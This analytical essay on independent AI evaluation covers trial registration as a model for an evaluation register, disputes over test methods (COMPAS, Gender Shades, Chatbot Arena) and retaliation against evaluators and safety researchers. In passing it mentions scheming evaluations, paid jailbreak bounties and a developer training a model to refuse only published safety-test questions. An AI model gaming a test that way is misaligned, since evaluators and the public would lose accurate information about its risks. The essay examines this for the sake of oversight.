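In 2001, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include leading medical journals, told authors to disclose the sponsor's role and said that journals should not publish studies in which the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. In 2004, the committee announced that its journals would consider a trial only if the researchers had publicly registered it before enrolling the first patient. This applied to trials that began enrolling from July 2005. A 2007 US law then required sponsors of many trials to register them and post results within about a year of completion.

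Deborah Zarin and colleagues (2005) counted 13,153 trials on the main American register in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, a rise of 73%.

Some evidence suggests that the reforms made the published record more honest, though this is harder to show. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined large heart and lung trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Kaplan and Irvin think registration is a likely reason, because researchers could no longer choose their main outcome after seeing the data. Better standard care may also have made the benefits of new treatments harder to prove.

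Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison in 2022 with four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported nearly half of the unfavourable trials, up from about a tenth in the earlier comparison, and the exaggeration of the drugs' benefits had roughly halved. The other unfavourable trials were still missing or misreported.

Enforcement was the main weakness. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) found that of 4,209 trials whose results were due under the American law, only 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The government had not yet fined anyone. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) also checked 67 trials in five leading journals against their registered plans. In 58, they found discrepancies serious enough to write to the journal about. These included 354 planned outcomes that the papers left out and 357 new ones that they added without saying so.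 The journals had mostly not compared the papers with the plans, even though the plans were public.

### What a register of AI evaluations would record

A register of AI evaluations would be useful only if evaluators made the first entry before they knew the result. That entry could contain:

- the evaluator, the developer and the question
- the models, under code names if necessary
- the access and the publication terms
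- the expected date of the report.

Later entries would record any change to the question or the access. The last entry would show whether the evaluator published and, if not, who blocked publication. It would also list the redactions, the company's reasons for them, and whether the evaluator thought they mattered.

With such a register, none of the four companies in METR's joint exercise could have withdrawn silently. Outsiders would also have had a dated record of what Apollo and OpenAI originally agreed, which might have shortened their argument in December. Transluce plans to document the conditions of its pilot under AEF-1, a disclosure standard for evaluators, but it will do so in its final report, and readers also need to know about evaluations that never produce a report.

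Drug trials are an imperfect model because a good investigation often changes direction. The team that examined the Hugging Face attack returned to OpenAI twice after questioning the data, and a register should not discourage that. Goldacre's findings suggest that the problem is undeclared changes, so a register could allow any change as long as the evaluator dated and explained it. It should probably also leave out tests that anyone can run from an ordinary account, because there are too many to register and the developer has little power to suppress them.

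Developers would object that an entry could reveal an unreleased model or point attackers to a weakness. Drug companies similarly objected that registration would reveal their commercial plans, but the journal editors required it anyway. An AI register could seal a sensitive entry for a fixed period and publish only that the entry exists.

It is less obvious who would make developers take part. Journal editors had leverage because companies wanted their trials published in prestigious journals, whereas METR and Apollo publish on their own websites. Evaluators could agree to refuse unregistered work, but a developer could then hire someone who had not agreed. Legislators could extend the disclosure duty in California's SB 53 to require a register entry for each evaluation.

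Even a complete register would not expose a report that misleads by omission. Turner and colleagues could identify the 11 misreported trials only because the FDA held its own copy of the results. An AI equivalent would need someone outside the developer to keep the unredacted reports, perhaps a government institute that already tests models. Developers could reasonably ask how well the institute protected those reports, since a single archive of every company's secrets would be an attractive target.

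## Disputes over methods

A company that doesn't control what an evaluator publishes can still argue that the evaluator tested badly. This is sometimes true, but at other times the company is moving the discussion to a question on which it looks better. The tests of fair objection described earlier help distinguish these cases, but applying them requires identifying which part of the method the company is attacking.

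### What a company can dispute

| Point in dispute | A good objection | A deflection |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The evaluator used a model that customers could no longer get | A newer version is better, but nobody outside may test it |
| Settings | The evaluator switched off a safeguard that every customer has | The company quotes results from settings that few customers use |
| Effort to draw out ability | Success depended on expert help that no attacker would have | Any determined attempt is "unrealistic" |
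| Scoring | The scorer counted refusals as harmful answers | Another measure looks better, with no account of what is wrong with the original |
| Step from result to real risk | Answering exam questions about viruses doesn't show that a model can help someone grow one | No test can establish risk, from a company that cites tests in its own favour |

A test's settings alone can greatly change a model's score. According to Reiter (2025), Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's model o1 on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix software bugs, and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter thinks OpenAI's changes to the set-up might be justified but made comparisons with other models meaningless. Such a large gap doesn't seem typical. When the research group Epoch AI ran GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, most of its scores closely matched the developers' own. Developers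 probably have fewer set-up choices on a question-and-answer test than on one in which the model uses software tools.

The reported success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 5% of the time, someone who can make 50 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A company that quotes 5% and an evaluator that quotes 92% agree about the model but disagree about whether an attacker could keep trying and would recognise a success.

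*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a test establishes only a lower bound on what a model can do, and that evaluators have to be better than attackers at finding possible misuse. Objecting to an alarming result because the evaluators tried too hard is therefore usually weak. It is a stronger objection that they didn't try hard enough to support a reassuring result, but the company has little reason to raise it.

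### ProPublica and Northpointe

COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of several thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

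Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the scores against ProPublica's data and found that a given score did correspond to much the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. She also showed why this was compatible with ProPublica's figures, using four quantities for each group:

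- p, the base rate: the share of the group who reoffend
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of people rated high risk who reoffend
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of reoffenders rated low risk
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk.

They are related by an identity:

FPR = p/(1−p) · (1−PPV)/PPV · (1−FNR)

A tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 for both groups will have different false positive rates if the groups' base rates differ. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, 500 reoffend, and the tool flags 65% of them, or 325. Those 325 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags about 542 people, including 217 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 43%. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.4, it flags 260 of the 400 reoffenders and about 173 of the 600 others, a false positive rate of 29%.

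In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal predictive values for the two groups could not also have had equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The predictive values calculated from these base rates and the published error rates are about 62% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so Northpointe's claim roughly holds in ProPublica's own data.

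Northpointe was therefore right that unequal false positive rates do not show that a score means different things for different races. But it had not shown that ProPublica's error rates were wrong or unimportant. Chouldechova calculated that if courts jailed everyone rated high risk and nobody rated low risk, each race's false positive rate would be the share of its non-reoffenders who went to jail. On the Florida figures, that share would be about twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The gap persisted among defendants charged with minor offences who had few prior offences.

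Northpointe's measure is useful to a judge who wants to know how likely a high-risk defendant is to reoffend, while ProPublica's is useful to a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the chance of being treated as if they would. Neither measure corrects for the fact that the data record only offences that came to official notice. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, the true reoffending rates of the two groups differ less than the recorded rates.

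ProPublica had published its data, so outsiders could work out what the two sides disagreed about. Northpointe kept its formula secret, but Chouldechova needed only the scores and outcomes for the analysis.

### Amazon and the Gender Shades follow-up

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, audited software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini asked whether publicly naming the companies had led them to improve their products. They tested the three products again in August 2018 with the same 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered.

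| Company | Darker-skinned women, original audit | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

All three named companies had improved, and the two newly tested companies, Amazon and Kairos, had higher error rates on darker-skinned women than any of them. This suggests that naming companies leads them to improve, but does not prove it, because there are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos. The named companies may also have improved partly by tuning their products to this kind of photograph.

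Amazon objected publicly in January 2019. Matt Wood, an executive in its cloud business, made four main points:

- Guessing gender is facial analysis, which differs from facial recognition, the matching of a face to a known person.
- The researchers had not used the latest version.
- Amazon advised police to accept only matches with at least 99% confidence.
- Amazon's own test of the newer version, on photographs of politicians and a million other faces, had produced no false matches at that threshold.

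The distinction between analysis and recognition is fair. A 31% error rate in guessing gender does not mean that the police would misidentify 31% of suspects, though readers of the news coverage might have thought so. Buolamwini answered that a company with a biased face product should expect people to doubt its other face products too, and asked about the demographic make-up of Amazon's test. A test that finds no errors is weak evidence of accuracy on darker-skinned women if few of them were in the photographs.

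The point about versions was also relevant, since Amazon had updated the software in November, but it did not show the figures were wrong for the product on sale in August. The confidence threshold applied to matching, so it was irrelevant to errors in guessing gender.

In December 2019, NIST published tests of 189 facial recognition algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others. The results support Buolamwini's suspicion about the industry in general, but they do not settle the question for Amazon, which had not submitted its software. Amazon mostly answered a finding about one product with evidence about another, though it made one good point about the finding's scope.

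### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented dispute over testing language models targeted an evaluator, Chatbot Arena, which students at the University of California, Berkeley started in 2023. Users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The project turns the votes into scores using a statistical method similar to those used to rank chess players. By the time of the dispute, it had become a for-profit company, LMArena.

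In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, of letting a few large companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Hemmadi (2025) notes in *Tech firms are gaming the most popular ranking of AI models* that 8 of the 13 authors had an interest in the matter because they worked for Cohere, a competing developer, or its research arm.

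Picking the best of several scores is misleading because every score is partly luck. If the random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score among 10 identical models will on average be about 15 points too high, and the best among 27 about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. In the team's simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

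The operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Some of their objections were good:

- The 100 points came from a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen, not from data about the leaderboard. LMArena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as fresh votes came in.
- The researchers had claimed that training on data from the leaderboard could improve performance by up to 112%. They had measured this on ArenaHard, an automated test of 500 questions with no human voters. The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* now says that the figure is for ArenaHard.

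Other objections were weaker. LMArena said the researchers had put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard and that the true figure was 40.9%. But the paper's 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The paper lists another 29.7% for models with published weights, which brings the total to 38.5%, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena also pointed out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, so the experiment cannot show a real difference between the copies. But a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from this kind of random variation.

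In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the programmer Willison (2025) complained that the operators' first replies skipped this issue. He wanted the leaderboard to state how many versions a company had tried and what each had scored. LMArena later promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. The fresh votes remove most of the luck from the score, but readers still can't see how many versions the company tried.

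If the versions differ, fresh votes won't remove the advantage of choosing among them. LMArena considers this choice a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. But the model that voters like best may not be the most useful one. Willison notes that voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a certain length. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned to please voters and differed from the one it released, and BetaKit reports that LMArena rebuked the company.

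LMArena's reply mostly corrected errors in the paper, and the corrections improved it. The main complaint still stands, because LMArena does not deny that companies could test many versions of a model and leave most of the scores unpublished.

### Disputes over safety findings

Public disputes between frontier developers and outside evaluators over a safety finding seem rare. One involved Google in September 2025. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, rated the versions of Google's Gemini for children and teenagers "high risk", partly because they could still give unsafe advice about drugs and mental health. Google told the news site TechCrunch that some responses had not worked as intended and that it had added safeguards. It also suggested that the report had covered features unavailable to under-18s, but said it could not be sure without seeing the test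 questions.

Google's response looks fair. The company conceded part of the finding, raised a specific doubt about the version tested, and admitted that it could not confirm the doubt. Nobody outside could resolve it either, because the test questions were private.

People can also use someone else's valid criticism as a deflection. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute criticised research on scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, among other faults, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Researchers can fix these specific faults. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said the criticism showed that the tests rested on a flawed methodology "effectively designed to grab headlines". The institute's points do not support that claim about the researchers' motives.

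Companies may not need to dispute a finding if they can ignore it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 179 outside findings of significant risk. For 154 of them, it found no specific and proportionate fix that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Some companies may have fixed the problem without announcing it, or had good reasons to think the finding was wrong, though evaluators and readers would have benefited from hearing those reasons.

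### Handling objections

Evaluators can prevent many disputes by fixing the model version, settings, number of attempts and scoring rule before the test, and asking the company for objections then. The company does not yet know the result, so it has less reason to invent faults. Outsiders can also compare its answer with any complaint it makes later.

If evaluators fix every detail of their methods in advance, the company can learn what to train for. Evaluators also need room to make changes, because they often discover a broken tool only when they read the first transcripts. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process but be free to adjust it as issues emerge, and to define their own measures instead of just validating the ones the company prefers. The COMPAS dispute suggests that evaluators should explain in advance why a measure matters and which others it may conflict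 with.

The company needs a chance to correct factual errors in the draft, perhaps two weeks. Even then, a large company could send 60 objections to a team of three people. The evaluator could ask the company to rank its objections and estimate how much each would change the result. For example, Amazon's objection about confidence thresholds would not have changed the gender error rates. Publishing a list of the changes to the draft would let readers see whether the company had corrected mistakes or only softened the wording.

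If the evaluator rejects an objection, the company should be able to publish a reply alongside the report. LMArena's reply was useful because it quoted specific claims and gave figures that others could check. A reply based on secret internal tests is much less useful unless the company lets someone else examine the tests.

A second evaluator can often settle disputes over versions, settings and scoring by running the test again. The company should not choose that evaluator, and the original report should not have to wait for the new result. Replication helps less when the dispute is about what to measure. A second team with ProPublica's data would have found the same error rates, and Northpointe could have given the same reply.

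Companies can also say, often truthfully, that they have updated the model since the test. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. This is reasonable for reassuring findings, but before letting an alarming one lapse, an evaluator should probably require evidence that the update fixed the problem. Otherwise, a company could clear its record by releasing minor updates.

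### Publishing tests without training models on them

All of these procedures work better when outsiders can see the test, but a developer can train its models on any test it can see. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. A developer could similarly train a model to refuse the published questions in a safety test while still answering other dangerous ones.

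Secret tests are hard for outsiders to check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators that hide some or all of their methods. Tests of whether AI could help make biological weapons show the problems with both public and secret testing. Epoch AI found that models had quickly reached the top of every clearly described public benchmark, while the methods of most other tests were so opaque that outsiders could not know what they measured. Some of that secrecy may be meant to keep dangerous information from spreading, though Epoch AI doubts that this fully explains it.

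When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every test question, even if the test is unpublished. Singh and colleagues note that companies serving their own models to the leaderboard could collect all the prompts sent to them. An evaluator's contract therefore needs to forbid the company from training on the test questions, and ideally from storing them.

Evaluators could publish their scoring rules and a sample of questions, and show the rest to a second evaluator. In the Gemini dispute, an independent reviewer could have checked whether Common Sense Media's questions and test accounts involved features meant for adults. Before a test, evaluators could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full question set, a short code that would change if anyone altered a question. Once they retired and published the questions, anyone could confirm that the set had not changed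 since before the test.

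## Retaliation against evaluators and attacks on their character

A company that can't fault an evaluator's methods may attack the evaluator instead. Retaliation is harm that a company or its allies do to someone for scrutinising the company or helping others to do so. It can be a dismissal, a lawsuit or a call to the person's employer. Discrediting weakens a finding without addressing it, by attacking the evaluator's honesty, competence or loyalties.

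### What has to be shown

An act can be backlash whatever its motive, but it is retaliation only if the scrutiny caused it. That makes retaliation a more serious accusation and a harder one to prove. Four kinds of evidence help:

- **Knowledge.** The people who made the decision knew about the scrutiny.
- **Motive.** The scrutiny had hurt the company or threatened to, or the company's own messages give it as the reason.
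- **Timing.** The harm followed soon after the scrutiny.
- **Different treatment.** The company was more lenient with people who did much the same thing but had not helped an evaluator.

Timing is the easiest of these to establish, but it is often misleading because a busy company does many things in any month. Different treatment of similar conduct is often more persuasive. Suppose two engineers each send a confidential chart to an outsider. If the company warns the one who sent it to a supplier but fires the one who sent it to an evaluator, the breach of confidentiality can't explain the difference.

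An accusation against an evaluator's character may be true, and it may be relevant to the finding, for example if the evaluator owns shares in the company.

### GlaxoSmithKline and John Buse

Outsiders rarely see a company's internal messages, but the US Senate Finance Committee obtained them in one case from the drug industry. Its staff report, *The Intimidation of Dr. John Buse and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2007), concerns a diabetes specialist at the University of North Carolina. In 1999, Buse told medical meetings that Avandia, a new diabetes drug made by SmithKline Beecham, might increase the risk of heart problems. SmithKline Beecham became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) the following year.

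In emails, executives called Buse a "renegade" and accused him of deliberately misrepresenting the data. The head of research wrote that the company could either sue him for defaming the drug or launch a planned campaign on its behalf. He also phoned the head of Buse's department. According to Buse, the company suggested it might hold him liable for a $4 billion fall in its market value.

Buse then signed a letter about his views on the drug's heart risks. Company officials called the letter his retraction and showed it to a firm assessing GSK's products for investors. He did write to the FDA about his concerns in 2000, but later told a colleague he was embarrassed to have caved in.

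GSK denied trying to silence Buse and said it had wanted to correct inaccurate statements. A company may do that, but GSK could have published a rebuttal instead of calling his department head and raising the possibility of a lawsuit. The emails show that GSK knew about his talks and come close to establishing its motive, and the pressure began within weeks of the talks. This looks like retaliation even without evidence of how the company treated doctors who erred in its favour.

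Buse's warning gained support in 2007, when an analysis of 42 trials by Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski found a 43% higher risk of heart attack among patients on Avandia. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010 but lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after a re-examination of a large trial did not confirm the higher risk. Whether Buse was right is therefore still debatable, but the pressure on him was wrong either way because it made the question harder to investigate.

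The emails took eight years to come out. Until then, an outsider who read the letter would have concluded that a doctor had looked at the evidence again and changed his mind.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

No comparable messages have emerged from OpenAI, which dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the end of September 2026. Korbak, who was METR's contact, and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

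OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune there was a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the three allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

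The researchers give more detail, in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies and in posts on X:

| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, by the researcher's account | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was the way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
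| Balesni | He believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety before OpenAI's near-term interests | His work on agreements between companies required contact with outsiders. Board members and executives knew of it, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

Both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni dealt with outsiders as part of their work, and Wang does not deny opening the email. But OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. Korbak and colleagues also mention a rumour about a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

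Outsiders can't tell from this evidence whether the dismissals were retaliation. OpenAI knew about Korbak's contact with METR, since it had assigned him to that role. It may also have had a motive, because METR's report had contradicted OpenAI's first account of the incident. But OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back for more data, and it signed a new agreement with METR in November. Both would be less likely if OpenAI wanted to punish people for helping METR.

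The timing fits both accounts. News of the dismissals broke five weeks after METR published its report and a month after The Information published leaked details about OpenAI's Astra model. The leak could have led to a general search for leakers. The three deny being the source and say the article harmed their work.

The best available comparison is from April 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers for feedback, after checking it for sensitive material, and that this was normal at the company. The case suggests OpenAI was already strict about such sharing before METR's investigation. But Aschenbrenner had also criticised the company's security, so his case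 doesn't show how OpenAI treated employees who hadn't scrutinised it. An employee who sent similar material to a supplier or an academic collaborator would be a better comparison, but no such case is public.

Companies often decline to discuss why they fired someone, partly to protect that person's privacy. Privacy is a weak reason here because the three have discussed the matter publicly, but OpenAI may also fear a lawsuit or not want to describe the secrets involved. OpenAI could give the evidence to its board's safety committee and let the committee say whether contact with METR was among the reasons for the firings.

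The case matters because external evaluators depend on employees to explain records and point out what is missing, even though firing an employee does not remove an evaluator's access. Those employees could be afraid to speak, as the three researchers say they are, even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal. An engineer who knows that METR's contact lost his job, but not which message caused it, can stay safe only by sending METR very little.

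The three are interested parties, and no survey of OpenAI's staff has tested their claim. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI has not ended that work. The November agreements did restrict access, including access to staff, but no public evidence connects those terms to the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Doing so would take the company little effort and would help even if OpenAI is right about the three.

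### The effective altruism charge

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. In mid-September 2026, a few days after Amodei called for embedded evaluators, senior figures in the Trump administration began attacking the movement, accusing it of promoting AI "doom", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

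The charge soon reached the evaluators. Curi reports that critics singled out people at METR, among others, for close ties both to effective altruism and to the companies they would be policing. The specific ties include:

- One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.
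- An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.
- METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and METR's own founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI.

METR answered that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety researchers also say that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to evaluating its models.

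These answers deal with part of the problem. An investigator whose spouse might soon help oversee the company under investigation has a conflict of interest, whatever either of them believes about AI. METR said when Christiano joined the board but not when anyone first discussed the appointment, which is the more relevant date. The usual remedies are to disclose the relationship or assign someone else. Nothing in the report suggests that the investigators were lenient toward OpenAI, but readers shouldn't have to judge a possible conflict by whether the report seems harsh enough. The move from Anthropic to METR is a milder concern, which a cooling-off period could address.

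In a post on X, the commentator Bass (2026) argued that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". He said METR depends on Anthropic's success because the Good Ventures Foundation, which he described as the main funder of a network of AI safety groups, holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock.

This raises a reasonable question. An evaluator whose main donor would lose billions if a company failed could hesitate to publish a finding that might ruin the company, even if the donor never interfered. How serious this is for METR depends on how much of its money comes from donors with such holdings. METR refuses money from developers, but that does not fully answer the question, because it announced in 2024 that it would receive about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many donors. A list of METR's large donors and their stakes in AI companies would help.

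But a grant from a donor that owns shares in a company is not a payment from the company. Bass also accuses the same network of profiting from exaggerated fear of AI. A wish to protect Anthropic's share price would make METR too lenient, while a wish to spread fear would make it too alarmist. Someone who alleges both motives can explain away any report METR publishes.

A charge of bias becomes guilt by association when it rests only on an evaluator's beliefs or friends. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may well choose tests that are likely to find danger, and critics can check the choice of tests for this. Most cancer researchers disapprove of smoking, but that did not make their findings about it wrong. An evaluator's worries about AI are a reason to check its work, but a finding that survives the check is no weaker because of who made it.

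The White House officials Curi describes were mostly discussing who should evaluate AI in future. A government choosing evaluators may reasonably prefer people less close to the companies, but it would then need to apply the same standard to the alternatives. Booz Allen and other commercial evaluators work for paying clients, which is a more direct financial tie than any reported for METR.

On 30 September 2026, an official at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that METR was part of an investigation that also covers OpenAI and Anthropic, Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. The FTC had opened the investigation before the Hugging Face incident, and an agency examining companies' safety claims has an obvious reason to want an evaluator's records, although the confirmation could look like punishment because it came two weeks after the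 attacks on effective altruism. By 26 October, the FTC had subpoenaed documents from OpenAI and Anthropic and said that other organisations would receive demands later, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. If METR has to hand over what companies told it in confidence, those companies may tell it less in future.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

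Legal demands can burden a small organisation even if it has done nothing wrong. In 2025, OpenAI was in litigation with Elon Musk, who had sued to stop its restructuring into a more conventional company. That October, NBC News reported that OpenAI's lawyers had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company. They included Encode, which had campaigned for California's SB 53, and The Midas Project, which publishes criticism of AI companies and tracks whether they keep their safety commitments.

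Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home in August, while the legislature was considering SB 53. He said the subpoena was for his private messages about the bill as well as information about Musk. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said OpenAI had asked for the group's communications with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees about the company's restructuring.

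Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. A party to a lawsuit is entitled to ask whether its opponent is secretly paying for outside support, so it was fair to ask Encode, which had chosen to take part in the case, whether Musk was funding it.

The demand for messages about SB 53 is much harder to justify, because the bill had little to do with Musk's claims. The Midas Project's conversations with journalists also seem only distantly related to those claims. Calvin said he objected to the demand for his messages and that OpenAI never replied, which suggests the company did not badly need the messages. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

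The broader demands therefore look like backlash, since they burdened critics without addressing the criticism. Retaliation is harder to establish because lawyers routinely ask for more than they expect to get, and no internal message shows that anyone at OpenAI meant to punish the nonprofits.

Most of the recipients were campaigners who had chosen to fight OpenAI politically, so the case is only indirect evidence of how OpenAI treats evaluators. The Midas Project is closer to being an evaluator because it examines safety practices using public documents. An evaluator such as METR would have even more to fear from a broad subpoena, because its files contain several companies' secrets. Its contracts should at least require it to warn those companies so that they can object in court.

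### Account bans and safe harbours

Independent researchers also risk losing their accounts. To find out whether a model will give dangerous advice, a researcher has to ask for some, which companies' terms of service generally forbid. An automated filter may then suspend the account, even if nobody at the company decided to retaliate. Companies can also ban researchers after an unwelcome finding. The image company Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who was showing that its product could reproduce frames from well-known films.

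*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that companies make a legal promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find, and a technical promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, or at least to offer a fair appeal. A company could keep out people who merely claim to be researchers by letting universities or another trusted body vet applicants, or by reviewing suspensions afterwards, when researchers can show what their tests were for. More than 350 people signed an accompanying open letter.

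Speakers repeated the demand at a workshop that October, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Deb Raji, who has audited AI systems, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said the law needed to explicitly protect research on bias and harmful outputs, as well as security testing. He added that real examples of research stopped out of fear would help make the case. Researchers who drop a project rarely announce it, so the size of the problem is largely a guess.

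Companies have adopted parts of the idea. Longpre and colleagues found that several already promised not to sue people who reported security flaws, but these promises mostly didn't cover tests for harmful or biased answers. Some companies also kept the right to decide who had acted in good faith. Developers have since paid outsiders to look for ways around their safeguards. Anthropic invited selected researchers to do this in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous questions about biology, but participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such a programme protects researchers from a ban but gives the company control over what they publish.

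A wide safe harbour could protect someone who wants to make a pathogen and claims to be doing research, and a company can't take back an answer. That risk justifies vetting people before they run the most dangerous tests, but it is a much weaker reason to ban someone who tests for political bias or copied film frames.

A company's promise also binds only that company. A US policy in place since 2022 directs prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but it does not clearly cover tests of a model's answers. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for AI safety research, reasoning that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control of their platforms. Unless legislators act, independent researchers therefore rely for most of their protection on the companies they test.

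### What whistleblower law covers

Employees have somewhat more protection. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal.

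California's SB 53 fills part of that gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports of a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This makes it much easier for an employee to win without an email in which the company admits its motive.

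The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with the authority to investigate, but it does not mention external evaluators. An engineer who told METR about a dangerous fault would have a weaker claim than one who told the attorney general the same thing, and Korbak's routine conversations with METR probably would not count as protected reports.

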